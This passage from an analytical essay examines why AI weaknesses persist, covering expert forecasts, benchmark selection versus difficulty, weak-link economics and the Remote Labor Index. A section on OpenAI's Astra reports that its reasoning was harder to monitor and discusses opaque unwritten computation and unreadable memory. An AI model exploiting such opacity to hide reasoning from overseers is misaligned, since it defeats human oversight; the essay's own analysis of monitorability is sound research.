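| LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | January 2022 | Wrong. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year |
| Marcus: no massive advance and no robust solution to hallucination in 2024 | Early 2024 | Right about hallucination. OpenAI's o3 result on ARC in December counts against the rest |
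| Marcus: much hype about agents in 2025, but little reliability outside narrow uses | January 2025 | Largely right. METR's November estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under three hours at 50% success |
| LeCun: within three to five years, nobody sensible would make a language model the central component of an AI system | January 2025 | Not due until 2028 at the earliest |
| Patel: even odds of AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and learning on the job like a person by 2032 | June 2025 | Not yet due |

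The critics did best when they predicted that a particular weakness would last another year. LeCun instead claimed that a model trained on text could never learn what happens to an object on a moving table, and he was proved wrong almost immediately. He was right that people rarely write this down, but a model could evidently infer it from related text.

Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is harder to judge because it gave no date by which progress should have stopped. Later progress in mathematics and on ARC is difficult to reconcile with its title, but its warnings about reliability have held up better.

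In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the efficiency gap between AI and people on the ARC puzzles would take fundamental science and new ideas. The later games allow a rough check, since ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person, so it learned efficiently from experience, but its computation was expensive.

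### What changed when a weakness yielded

Reasoning models combined new training with more computation per answer, so outsiders can't tell which change made it possible to solve competition mathematics and the first ARC puzzles. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, much of the gain came from memory outside the network.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's models have become much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. He gives no figures, but he credits better pretraining. If he is right, earlier models were well short of what a single pass can do, and the theoretical limit didn't cause all of their failures.

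New model designs are the least documented of these changes. Small recursive networks did surprisingly well on ARC puzzles, but the leading scores came from large language models whose makers keep the details secret.

### Astra's reported design

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an unusual technique had improved the model's performance while making less of its reasoning visible. The reported technique is recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which text passes through some layers more than once before the model produces a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs through all 22 of its layers twice, which gives it the computation of 44 layers with the parameters of 22.

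OpenAI's published statements do not confirm the report. Neither its release announcement nor Pachocki's essay mentions looping. On social media, Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo pointed out that he did not deny using recurrent depth.

Kahn (2026) comes closest to confirming the looped design in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*. He describes it as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

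If the report is true, Astra still has a fixed depth, because twice a fixed number is also fixed. A loop of this kind would not take it out of TC⁰, because the number of passes has to grow with the input to do that. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that growth with the logarithm of the input's length is probably enough. On the bus map, each pass can double the length of the routes already found by joining them in pairs, so ten passes can cover journeys of 1,024 rides. Making a network wider doesn't have the same effect unless the width grows impractically fast.

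Extra depth could still help on problems of ordinary size. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information the model memorised, so it wouldn't supply a birthday the model hadn't learned. Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. In a September 2026 experiment that Raschka discusses, looping saved only 6.8% to 18% in training when computation per token, parameters and memory were held roughly equal. Raschka thinks Astra's strength comes mainly from better training methods and data.

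OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra solves problems with fewer written steps. Either a deeper network or better training might reduce the number of steps. Sol uses far fewer tokens than Luna, a smaller model in the same family, to reach the same performance, and nobody attributes that difference to looping.

In a full-bandwidth transformer, the network's internal state passes from each token to the next, so a chain of unwritten computation can run through the whole text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the depth of unwritten computation in open models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers, but could increase greatly with this design. If a laboratory adopted this design without changing its training and a long-standing weakness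 disappeared, that would be strong evidence of an architectural limit. Astra doesn't provide this test, because its training changed too.

### Whether a model with tools is the same architecture

Adding a notebook or a code interpreter doesn't change the network's layers or parameters, so if an ability appears as soon as developers add one, the network could already do its part of the task. But the combined system can compute things that the network can't compute in one pass, which makes it a different machine in the theorists' sense. The difference can be large. If a model has a lasting memory that people can't read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of its hidden computation as unbounded, because any amount of earlier computation could have produced the memory's contents.

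Which system to judge therefore depends on the claim. LeCun and Sutton make claims about how the network learns, and a notebook doesn't change how it learns. Marcus asks for a system with symbolic operations, and a network that writes and runs programs has them. Someone hiring an agent to do accounts has little reason to care which part does the arithmetic, but it matters when comparing the agent with humans. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of Astra and its tools, because ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

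## How to separate selection from difficulty

A weakness may persist because developers neglected it or because it is hard to fix. Checking whether the abilities that got the most effort improved the most can give the wrong answer about which explanation is right, even with perfect records, because developers don't spread their effort at random.

### A model of improvement

Suppose that an ability's improvement over a year, in points on a test, is:

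I = G + bE − D

G is general progress, the points any ability gains from larger models, better data and better training methods, whether or not anyone is aiming at it. E is the amount of effort aimed at the ability, and b is the number of points each unit of effort adds. D is difficulty, or how many fewer points the ability gains than a very easy one would from the same progress and effort. Real scores also include luck and measurement error.

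In this invented example, general progress is worth 25 points, and every unit of effort adds 3 points to any ability at either of two laboratories:

| Ability | Difficulty | Effort at A | Improvement at A | Effort at B | Improvement at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting units | 2 | 1 | 26 | 7 | 44 |
| Reading tables | 8 | 3 | 26 | 5 | 32 |
| Reading maps | 14 | 5 | 26 | 3 | 20 |
| Judging distances | 20 | 7 | 26 | 1 | 8 |

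Laboratory A puts the most effort into its hardest problems, and the extra effort exactly cancels the extra difficulty. Every ability therefore improves by 26 points, however much effort it gets. This makes effort look useless, even though it produced 21 of the 26 points in judging distances.

Laboratory B prefers easy problems. Its improvement rises from 8 points to 44 as effort rises from 1 unit to 7, so each unit of effort appears to add 6 points, twice its real effect.

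Comparing the two laboratories on the same ability gives the right answer. Laboratory A spent two more units than B on map reading and gained six more points, or three points per unit. The other rows give the same result because the difficulty is the same for both laboratories and cancels out.

### Missing successes and missing records

Developers also work on hard problems for longer, because they finish the easy ones and move on. Suppose models have 60 easy weaknesses and 40 hard ones, and developers work on half of each. Within a year, they fix 80% of the easy weaknesses they work on and 10% of the hard ones. General progress removes 20% of the neglected easy weaknesses and none of the neglected hard ones. Effort has helped, since 26 of the 50 targeted weaknesses are gone, compared with 6 of the 50 neglected ones.

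People soon stop discussing a weakness once it disappears. Of the 24 targeted weaknesses that remain, 18 are hard, and anyone who studies only those 24 will see a year of work and no successes. Hallucination, abstract puzzles, long tasks and spatial reasoning became famous partly because they lasted, so conclusions drawn only from those four have the same bias.

New benchmarks add to this bias when their builders choose tasks that models still do badly. Epoch AI, for example, has recommended building new tests around images, partly because models seem to reason worse about visual and spatial problems than about text.

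Outsiders also lack the records the toy example assumes. Laboratories publish scores on dozens of benchmarks but rarely say how much work went into each ability. The review *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of general improvement, leaked test questions, preparation for particular benchmarks, and training on a narrow set of useful tasks. Its low-confidence guess is 25% for each.

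### How much improvement is general

Researchers can estimate general progress from how benchmark scores rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds a weighted sum of the scores, called a component, that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation, a model's overall strength almost determines its score on each test.

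Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. They then related each component to the computation used in training:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the model's score on the component and C is its training computation. All models in a family share the same θ and ν, where a family means models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. This line fitted closely within most families. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, which suggests that much of its skill as an agent came with general progress.

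Differences between families are harder to interpret. A family trained mainly on code may gain programming ability faster than others as computation increases, so its θ for programming reflects the focus on code as well as the general quality of its training.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in 84 newer models and 133 benchmarks. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points. Two components explained more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with no gaps, but those parts were small. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models, which left little room for more components to appear. Many of the scores also came from the models' own developers.

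General progress looks smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component captures about half the variation in scores. Analyzing old and new models together can exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI points out that a 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost any test, so including both makes unrelated abilities appear linked.

Even a very large general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability improves and everything else improves with it. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In the model above, G and bE rise together, and the analysis counts both as general progress.

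Estimates of difficulty have a similar problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula puts very different benchmarks on one scale, but D measures only how badly models do on them. If every laboratory neglected map reading, models would score poorly on it and its estimated D would be high, even if a week of training could fix the weakness. Ho and colleagues also think the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

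### Comparing laboratories with different priorities

The method that worked in the toy example requires laboratories with known, different priorities and a way to remove differences in overall strength. Ho and colleagues compared each model's scores with those their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google on images.

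Epoch AI's second component shows a similar split. Models score high on it if they do well as agents but relatively poorly on images and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and Epoch AI jokingly named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's public emphasis on coding agents.

This design fails if the only evidence of a laboratory's priorities is what its models do well. It can also fail if a task is harder for some laboratories than for others. A company with a huge video collection may find visual training cheaper than its rivals do, so difficulty doesn't cancel out as fully as it did in the table.

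### Before and after a new measure

If targeting matters, an ability should improve faster once a popular benchmark gives developers a reason to work on it. Testing this requires scores from before the benchmark's release and a comparable ability that got no new benchmark. Suppose scores rise from 20% to 50% on the benchmarked ability and from 20% to 35% on the comparison ability. General progress would explain 15 points of the larger rise, and targeting might explain the other 15.

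People often build a benchmark when an ability is about to become useful, and that ability might have improved quickly even without the benchmark. Scores can also rise without any work on the ability if the builders kept questions that models had missed by bad luck.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a related change. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that prepare a model for the kind of task in a benchmark, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. Training on the test task in this way is legitimate, unlike training on the test's actual questions. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023 using this formula:

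A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c, more computation doesn't improve accuracy, and above it α sets how quickly accuracy rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage after allowing for computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. These gaps alone don't establish whether the newer models were trained for the tests or simply trained better.

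### Private and altered tests

Changing a test's question format can help separate those explanations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. When they scored models by which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the text, newer models had no significant advantage. When they listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

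Removing the multiple-choice format from MMLU almost eliminated the newer models' lead. They had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and there was little sign that they knew more.

Private questions can reveal whether a model has memorised the public ones but, as with the ARC puzzles, not whether it has practised on similar questions.

Writing new questions after training doesn't separate selection from difficulty either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested time-series forecasting models using only data published after the models were built. The models still did better on kinds of data that were probably in their pretraining data. Two plausible measures of difficulty, the strength of seasonal patterns and the irregularity of the series, did not explain where the models did well. These weren't language models, but the same problem could easily affect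 a new set of exam questions.

### Abilities that nobody targeted

An ability that no one tries to improve would show what general progress achieves alone, since the model becomes I = G − D when E is zero. If many such abilities improved as fast as heavily targeted ones of similar difficulty, the selection explanation would be doubtful. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component. But outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for an AI model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

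An obscure board game is a reasonable candidate for a control, because developers are unlikely to target it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) has models play Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they learn from earlier games. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they did. However, developers are very likely to target learning from experience, so the benchmark is a better control for knowledge of the game than for the ability it measures.

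Researchers would need a varied set of controls, because a single odd task could be unusually hard. They would also have to keep the controls private, since developers can quickly start targeting a weakness once it is published.

### Equal training

Experimenters can also control effort directly by giving every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all their models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice examples before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

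They then copied the older models and trained only some of the copies. The trained copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. Giving both groups further training removed almost all the difference. This is strong evidence that targeting can create gaps as large as those between generations of models, at least on these two tests.

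*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. After the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The share of the variation explained by one general component rose from 70% to 86%, so differences in preparation had probably caused much of the models' unevenness.

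The choice of benchmarks may have contributed to this result. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of rankings, but a search for intrinsic difficulty needs to include tasks on which models don't improve with training.

Giving models the same preparation also shrank the gains from some reasoning training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, these versions beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave the original and the later versions the same short course of reinforcement learning. It began with one solved example and continued on the test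 questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer a model gave most often. This removed most of the 27-point gap.

Models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so familiarity with the task did not explain the whole difference. The short course of training may also have taught the original model some mathematics, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that it was equally able before the training.

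All of these studies compare models. To compare abilities, researchers could take one open model, train separate copies on different abilities with equal budgets, and see how quickly each copy improves. *No Second Run* (2026) provides a useful measure. When its researchers trained various models on the same material, most scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

score = a + k log₁₀ n

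Here n is the number of examples, a is a constant, and k is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in data. Suppose k is 15 for reading tables and 2 for judging distances. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 would add 30 points for tables and 4 for distances. If models were weak at both, the weakness at tables would more likely come from neglect, and the weakness at distances from difficulty.

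The budgets are hard to equalize because two sets of 1,000 examples can differ greatly in quality. Wang and Heckel found that accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which data set supplied the 1,000 examples. A flat curve might therefore reflect poor examples rather than an ability that is hard to learn.

A training set's value also depends on what the model has already learned. *OpenDataArena* (2025) ranked training sets by how much they helped two generations of Qwen models. The two rankings were very similar for mathematics, with a correlation of 0.90. For general instructions the correlation was −0.32, so the sets that helped the older model most tended to help the newer one less. Its researchers suspect that the newer model had already learned most of what those sets teach.

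Testing a small model can also make an ability look harder than it is. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, older models began to beat random guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations of pretraining computation. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as much. Experimenters should therefore repeat the comparison at several model sizes before attributing a flat curve to intrinsic difficulty.

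### Why laboratories differ in abstention

Willingness to say "I don't know" is a good trait to study with these designs, because it varies so much between laboratories. On the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rates in two Google models and Command A+, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. All the models faced the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences. General capability doesn't explain them well either, since the most accurate model wasn't among the most cautious.

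The timing also fits a difference in priorities. After the benchmark's release in November 2025, Google's hallucination rate fell steeply, OpenAI's swung up and down, and Anthropic's rose. A shared technical obstacle would not make the three companies' rates move in different directions. But there is no similar, unbenchmarked ability to compare against, so we can't tell what would have happened without the benchmark, and Google may have started working on hallucination before the release.

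Memorised questions are unlikely to explain Google's improvement. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers could still have trained models on similar short questions. Testing the same models on long answers with citations would help show whether Google improved its models' general ability to notice missing knowledge or only their habits on short questions.

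This is good evidence that a developer's choices strongly affect how often its models abstain. It is weaker evidence about effort, because Google hasn't disclosed what it did, and raising the confidence threshold for answering can be enough to make a model abstain more often.

### Why the two causes interact

Developers choose problems partly because they expect to solve them, so a problem's difficulty helps determine how much effort it gets. Chollet and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that society would search for problems that are both important and cheap enough to automate.

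How much a unit of effort improves an ability may also depend on difficulty, although every unit has the same effect in the model above. Suppose instead that a unit adds 3 points to an easy ability and 1 point to a hard one. A developer with six units spends them all on the easy ability, which gains 18 points while the hard one gains none.

This 18-point gap has no single split between selection and difficulty. Giving the hard ability six units of effort as well would raise it by 6 points and reduce the gap to 12. Making it as easy as the other ability, but still giving it no effort, would leave the gap at 18. Making both changes would close the gap.

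The developer also neglected the hard ability because it was hard. If a new training method later made it easier to improve, the developer might start working on it and quickly succeed. The ability would then look to outsiders as if it had only needed attention.

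## What persistent weaknesses imply for forecasts of automation

Employers pay for finished work, so a forecast of automation has to account for the parts of a job that AI does badly. One lasting weakness can hold back automation of the whole job if nothing else makes up for it.

Economists call this the weak-link argument. Its best-known version is the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the name comes from the faulty seal that caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a failure at any one step ruins the whole product.

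Suppose designing a kitchen takes ten tasks of an hour each. An AI does nine of them perfectly, but the tenth is working out whether everything fits in the room, and it gets that right only one time in ten. Working alone, it produces a usable design only 10% of the time, even though it can do nine-tenths of the work.

If AI automates nine of the ten tasks in designing a kitchen, the gain in output depends on whether workers can move to the tenth. If each task takes an hour, a designer who used to do all ten now needs one hour per design instead of ten, so output rises tenfold. But if ten specialists did one task each, and the other nine can't do the remaining task, the firm still finishes only one design an hour, though it can save nine salaries.

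Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for cases in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. It assumes that AI becomes unlimitedly productive at some tasks while people put the same effort as before into the rest:

greatest possible output/original output = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the automated part improves by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 for software. With that value and a θ of 0.9, the limit is 0.1^(−1/3), or 2.15, so unlimited progress on nine tasks would only slightly more than double output. The limit is very sensitive to σ. It rises to ten times the original output when σ is 0.5, and there is no limit when σ is 1 or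 above.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's argument that making some steps more reliable raises the value of the human steps that remain. For example, a kitchen might be usable only if ten independent tasks all succeed. If nine of them each succeed 90% of the time, raising the tenth from 90% to 100% increases the share of usable kitchens from 35% to 39%. If the other nine always succeed, the same improvement increases the share from 90% to 100%. An employer then has more reason to pay for good work on the last task, and a developer has more reason to automate it.

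### When checking is cheap

AI doesn't have to master the tenth task to save time on it, provided that a person can quickly tell whether the result is right. Suppose the task takes a person d minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. The person checks every attempt and redoes the failures, which takes c + (1 − p)d minutes on average. This is less than d only if:

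c < p × d

If an AI succeeds at an hour-long task half the time, a person who checks its work for six minutes and redoes the task when it fails spends 36 minutes on average. If the check takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and working without the AI is faster. At a 10% success rate, the check has to take less than six minutes for the AI to save time.

The rule assumes that the checker catches every mistake. It also helps explain why some weaknesses matter more at work than others. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but the people who checked long cited answers for Fan and colleagues needed about an hour per answer.

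### More code than finished software

Demirer and colleagues tested the weak-link argument on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

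| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. As AI made code easier to write, these later stages became the bottleneck. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that AI's effect on productivity depends largely on whether it eases such bottlenecks.

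The bottleneck may then have moved again, to the people who use the software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or customers take a long time to find good ones. If the limit is customers' attention, fixing every weakness in the models would not remove it.

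This evidence fits the weak-link argument but doesn't prove it. Demirer and colleagues chose σ to match the decline from stage to stage, so its low value isn't independent confirmation. They couldn't measure quality directly, and developers may have written more code that wasn't worth releasing. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### The Remote Labor Index

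*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can finish whole projects. It uses 240 pieces of digital work, mostly past jobs bought from professionals on the freelance site Upwork. They include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

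An agent receives the client's brief and the files for the job. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

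Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two people who rejected every project would agree 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. From about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues identified four kinds of failure, and some projects had more than one:

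| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building or playing a game. The successes included logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts.

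By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from a better harness, which now gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic that inspected their work and sent it back for changes. The agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon would summarize these results poorly. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

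The best score had therefore doubled four times in 13 months. Models still misjudge depth and layout in photographs, but that weakness did not keep the whole index near zero, even though many of the projects are visual. One possible reason is that an agent building a 3D model can read exact measurements from the file instead of estimating them from a picture.

The 41.3% score isn't the share of freelancers AI can replace, because the index leaves out physical work and work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. It also leaves out some programming, at which AI is strong, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in their web-based system. Clients also pay for failed attempts. On a $200 project, a 15.8% chance of success saves about $32 on average and a 41.3% chance saves about $83, before the cost of running the agent and checking its work. The July tests allowed Fable 5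 to spend up to $150.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours. This could be the effect Autor described, but clients may also use AI mainly for bigger projects.

The gap between partial and finished work appears in office jobs too. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met about two-thirds of the marking criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

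### Forecasts that a weakness would last

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He reviewed his March 2025 article and the forecasts that he and others made for LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

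| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

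Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The largest forecasting errors concerned new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected AI's ability to have new ideas to lag further behind its ability to solve hard problems with known answers, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Soon afterwards, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. ARC Prize was similarly wrong to expect that AI would keep needing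 far more moves than people in unfamiliar games.

Todd's review is informative but informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, several of their deadlines hadn't passed, and the results aren't independent, since one fast trend would beat many forecasts at once. Most of the surprises were in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by then. This fits the weak-link argument, which predicts slow economic change despite fast progress on tasks, but it could also be because companies take time to adopt any new technology.

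### Forecasts that a weakness would disappear

Predictions that AI would soon take over whole jobs have done worse. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted only one as correct, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

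Five cases are far too few to establish a success rate, and the site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions. Some may still come true, but later than predicted. But Hinton's mistake illustrates the weak-link problem. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so a system that reads scans accurately doesn't do the whole job.

AI became better at new mathematics than sceptics expected, because they underestimated how quickly an ability can improve when its results can be checked. Optimists who expected jobs to disappear overlooked the other tasks those jobs involve.

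### Can the age of a weakness predict its end?

A simple forecasting rule is that a weakness that has lasted n years will probably last about n more. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a general rule of this kind in 1993. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it lasts at least r more years is then:

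n/(n + r)

For a weakness that is three years old, the rule gives a 50% chance that it lasts at least three more years. It also gives a 25% chance that the weakness disappears within one year and a 25% chance that it lasts at least nine more, so the rule is very imprecise even if its assumption holds.

A few benchmarks with well-documented histories provide a rough test:

| Test | First measured | Evidence of heavy targeting | Near the maximum |
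|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024 | By November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | From launch | November 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Unclear | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, with memory preserved | March 2026 | From launch | September 2026 |
| Judging layout in images | 2024 | January 2026 | Not yet |

In November 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was five years old, so the rule gave it a 71% chance of lasting at least two more years, but it didn't last that long. If we count only from the start of 2024, the year well-funded startups turned to it, the chance was about 31%. The start of heavy targeting was the better starting point here, but one case can't show that it usually is.

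The estimate for spatial reasoning depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from mid-2024, when simple tests exposed the weakness, would give even odds that it lasts until about May 2029. Counting from January 2026, when several developers were demonstrably working on it, moves that date up to about November 2027. The rule doesn't fit long tasks at all, because testers keep making the tasks longer.

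The rule is also most wrong just before a weakness disappears. Its middle estimate for the total lifespan is always 2n, which is too short during the first half of the actual lifespan and too long during the second. A forecaster who relied on it would have been most confident in ARC-AGI-1's survival just before OpenAI's o3 made its breakthrough.

### Survivors and sudden collapse

Old weaknesses can look hard to fix because the easy ones have already been fixed. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses. Each of the 80 easy ones has a 60% chance of being fixed in any year, and each of the 20 hard ones has a 5% chance. The average chance is 49% in the first year. After five years, about 16 weaknesses remain, nearly all of them hard, and the average chance has fallen to 8% even though no weakness has become harder to fix.

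Age is therefore useful evidence that a weakness belongs to the hard group, as long as nothing else changes. If a new training method made half of the remaining hard weaknesses easy, the average chance of disappearing within a year would jump from 8% to 34%, and a forecaster could not have predicted the jump from the age of the weaknesses. Reasoning models brought this kind of change to competition mathematics and the ARC puzzles.

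Looking mainly at solved weaknesses creates the opposite bias. Researchers tend to write up a benchmark's history once models have beaten it, so the table probably makes weaknesses look shorter-lived than they are. A fair test of the rule would follow every benchmark from its launch, including those that models never master.

### Evidence that should change a forecast

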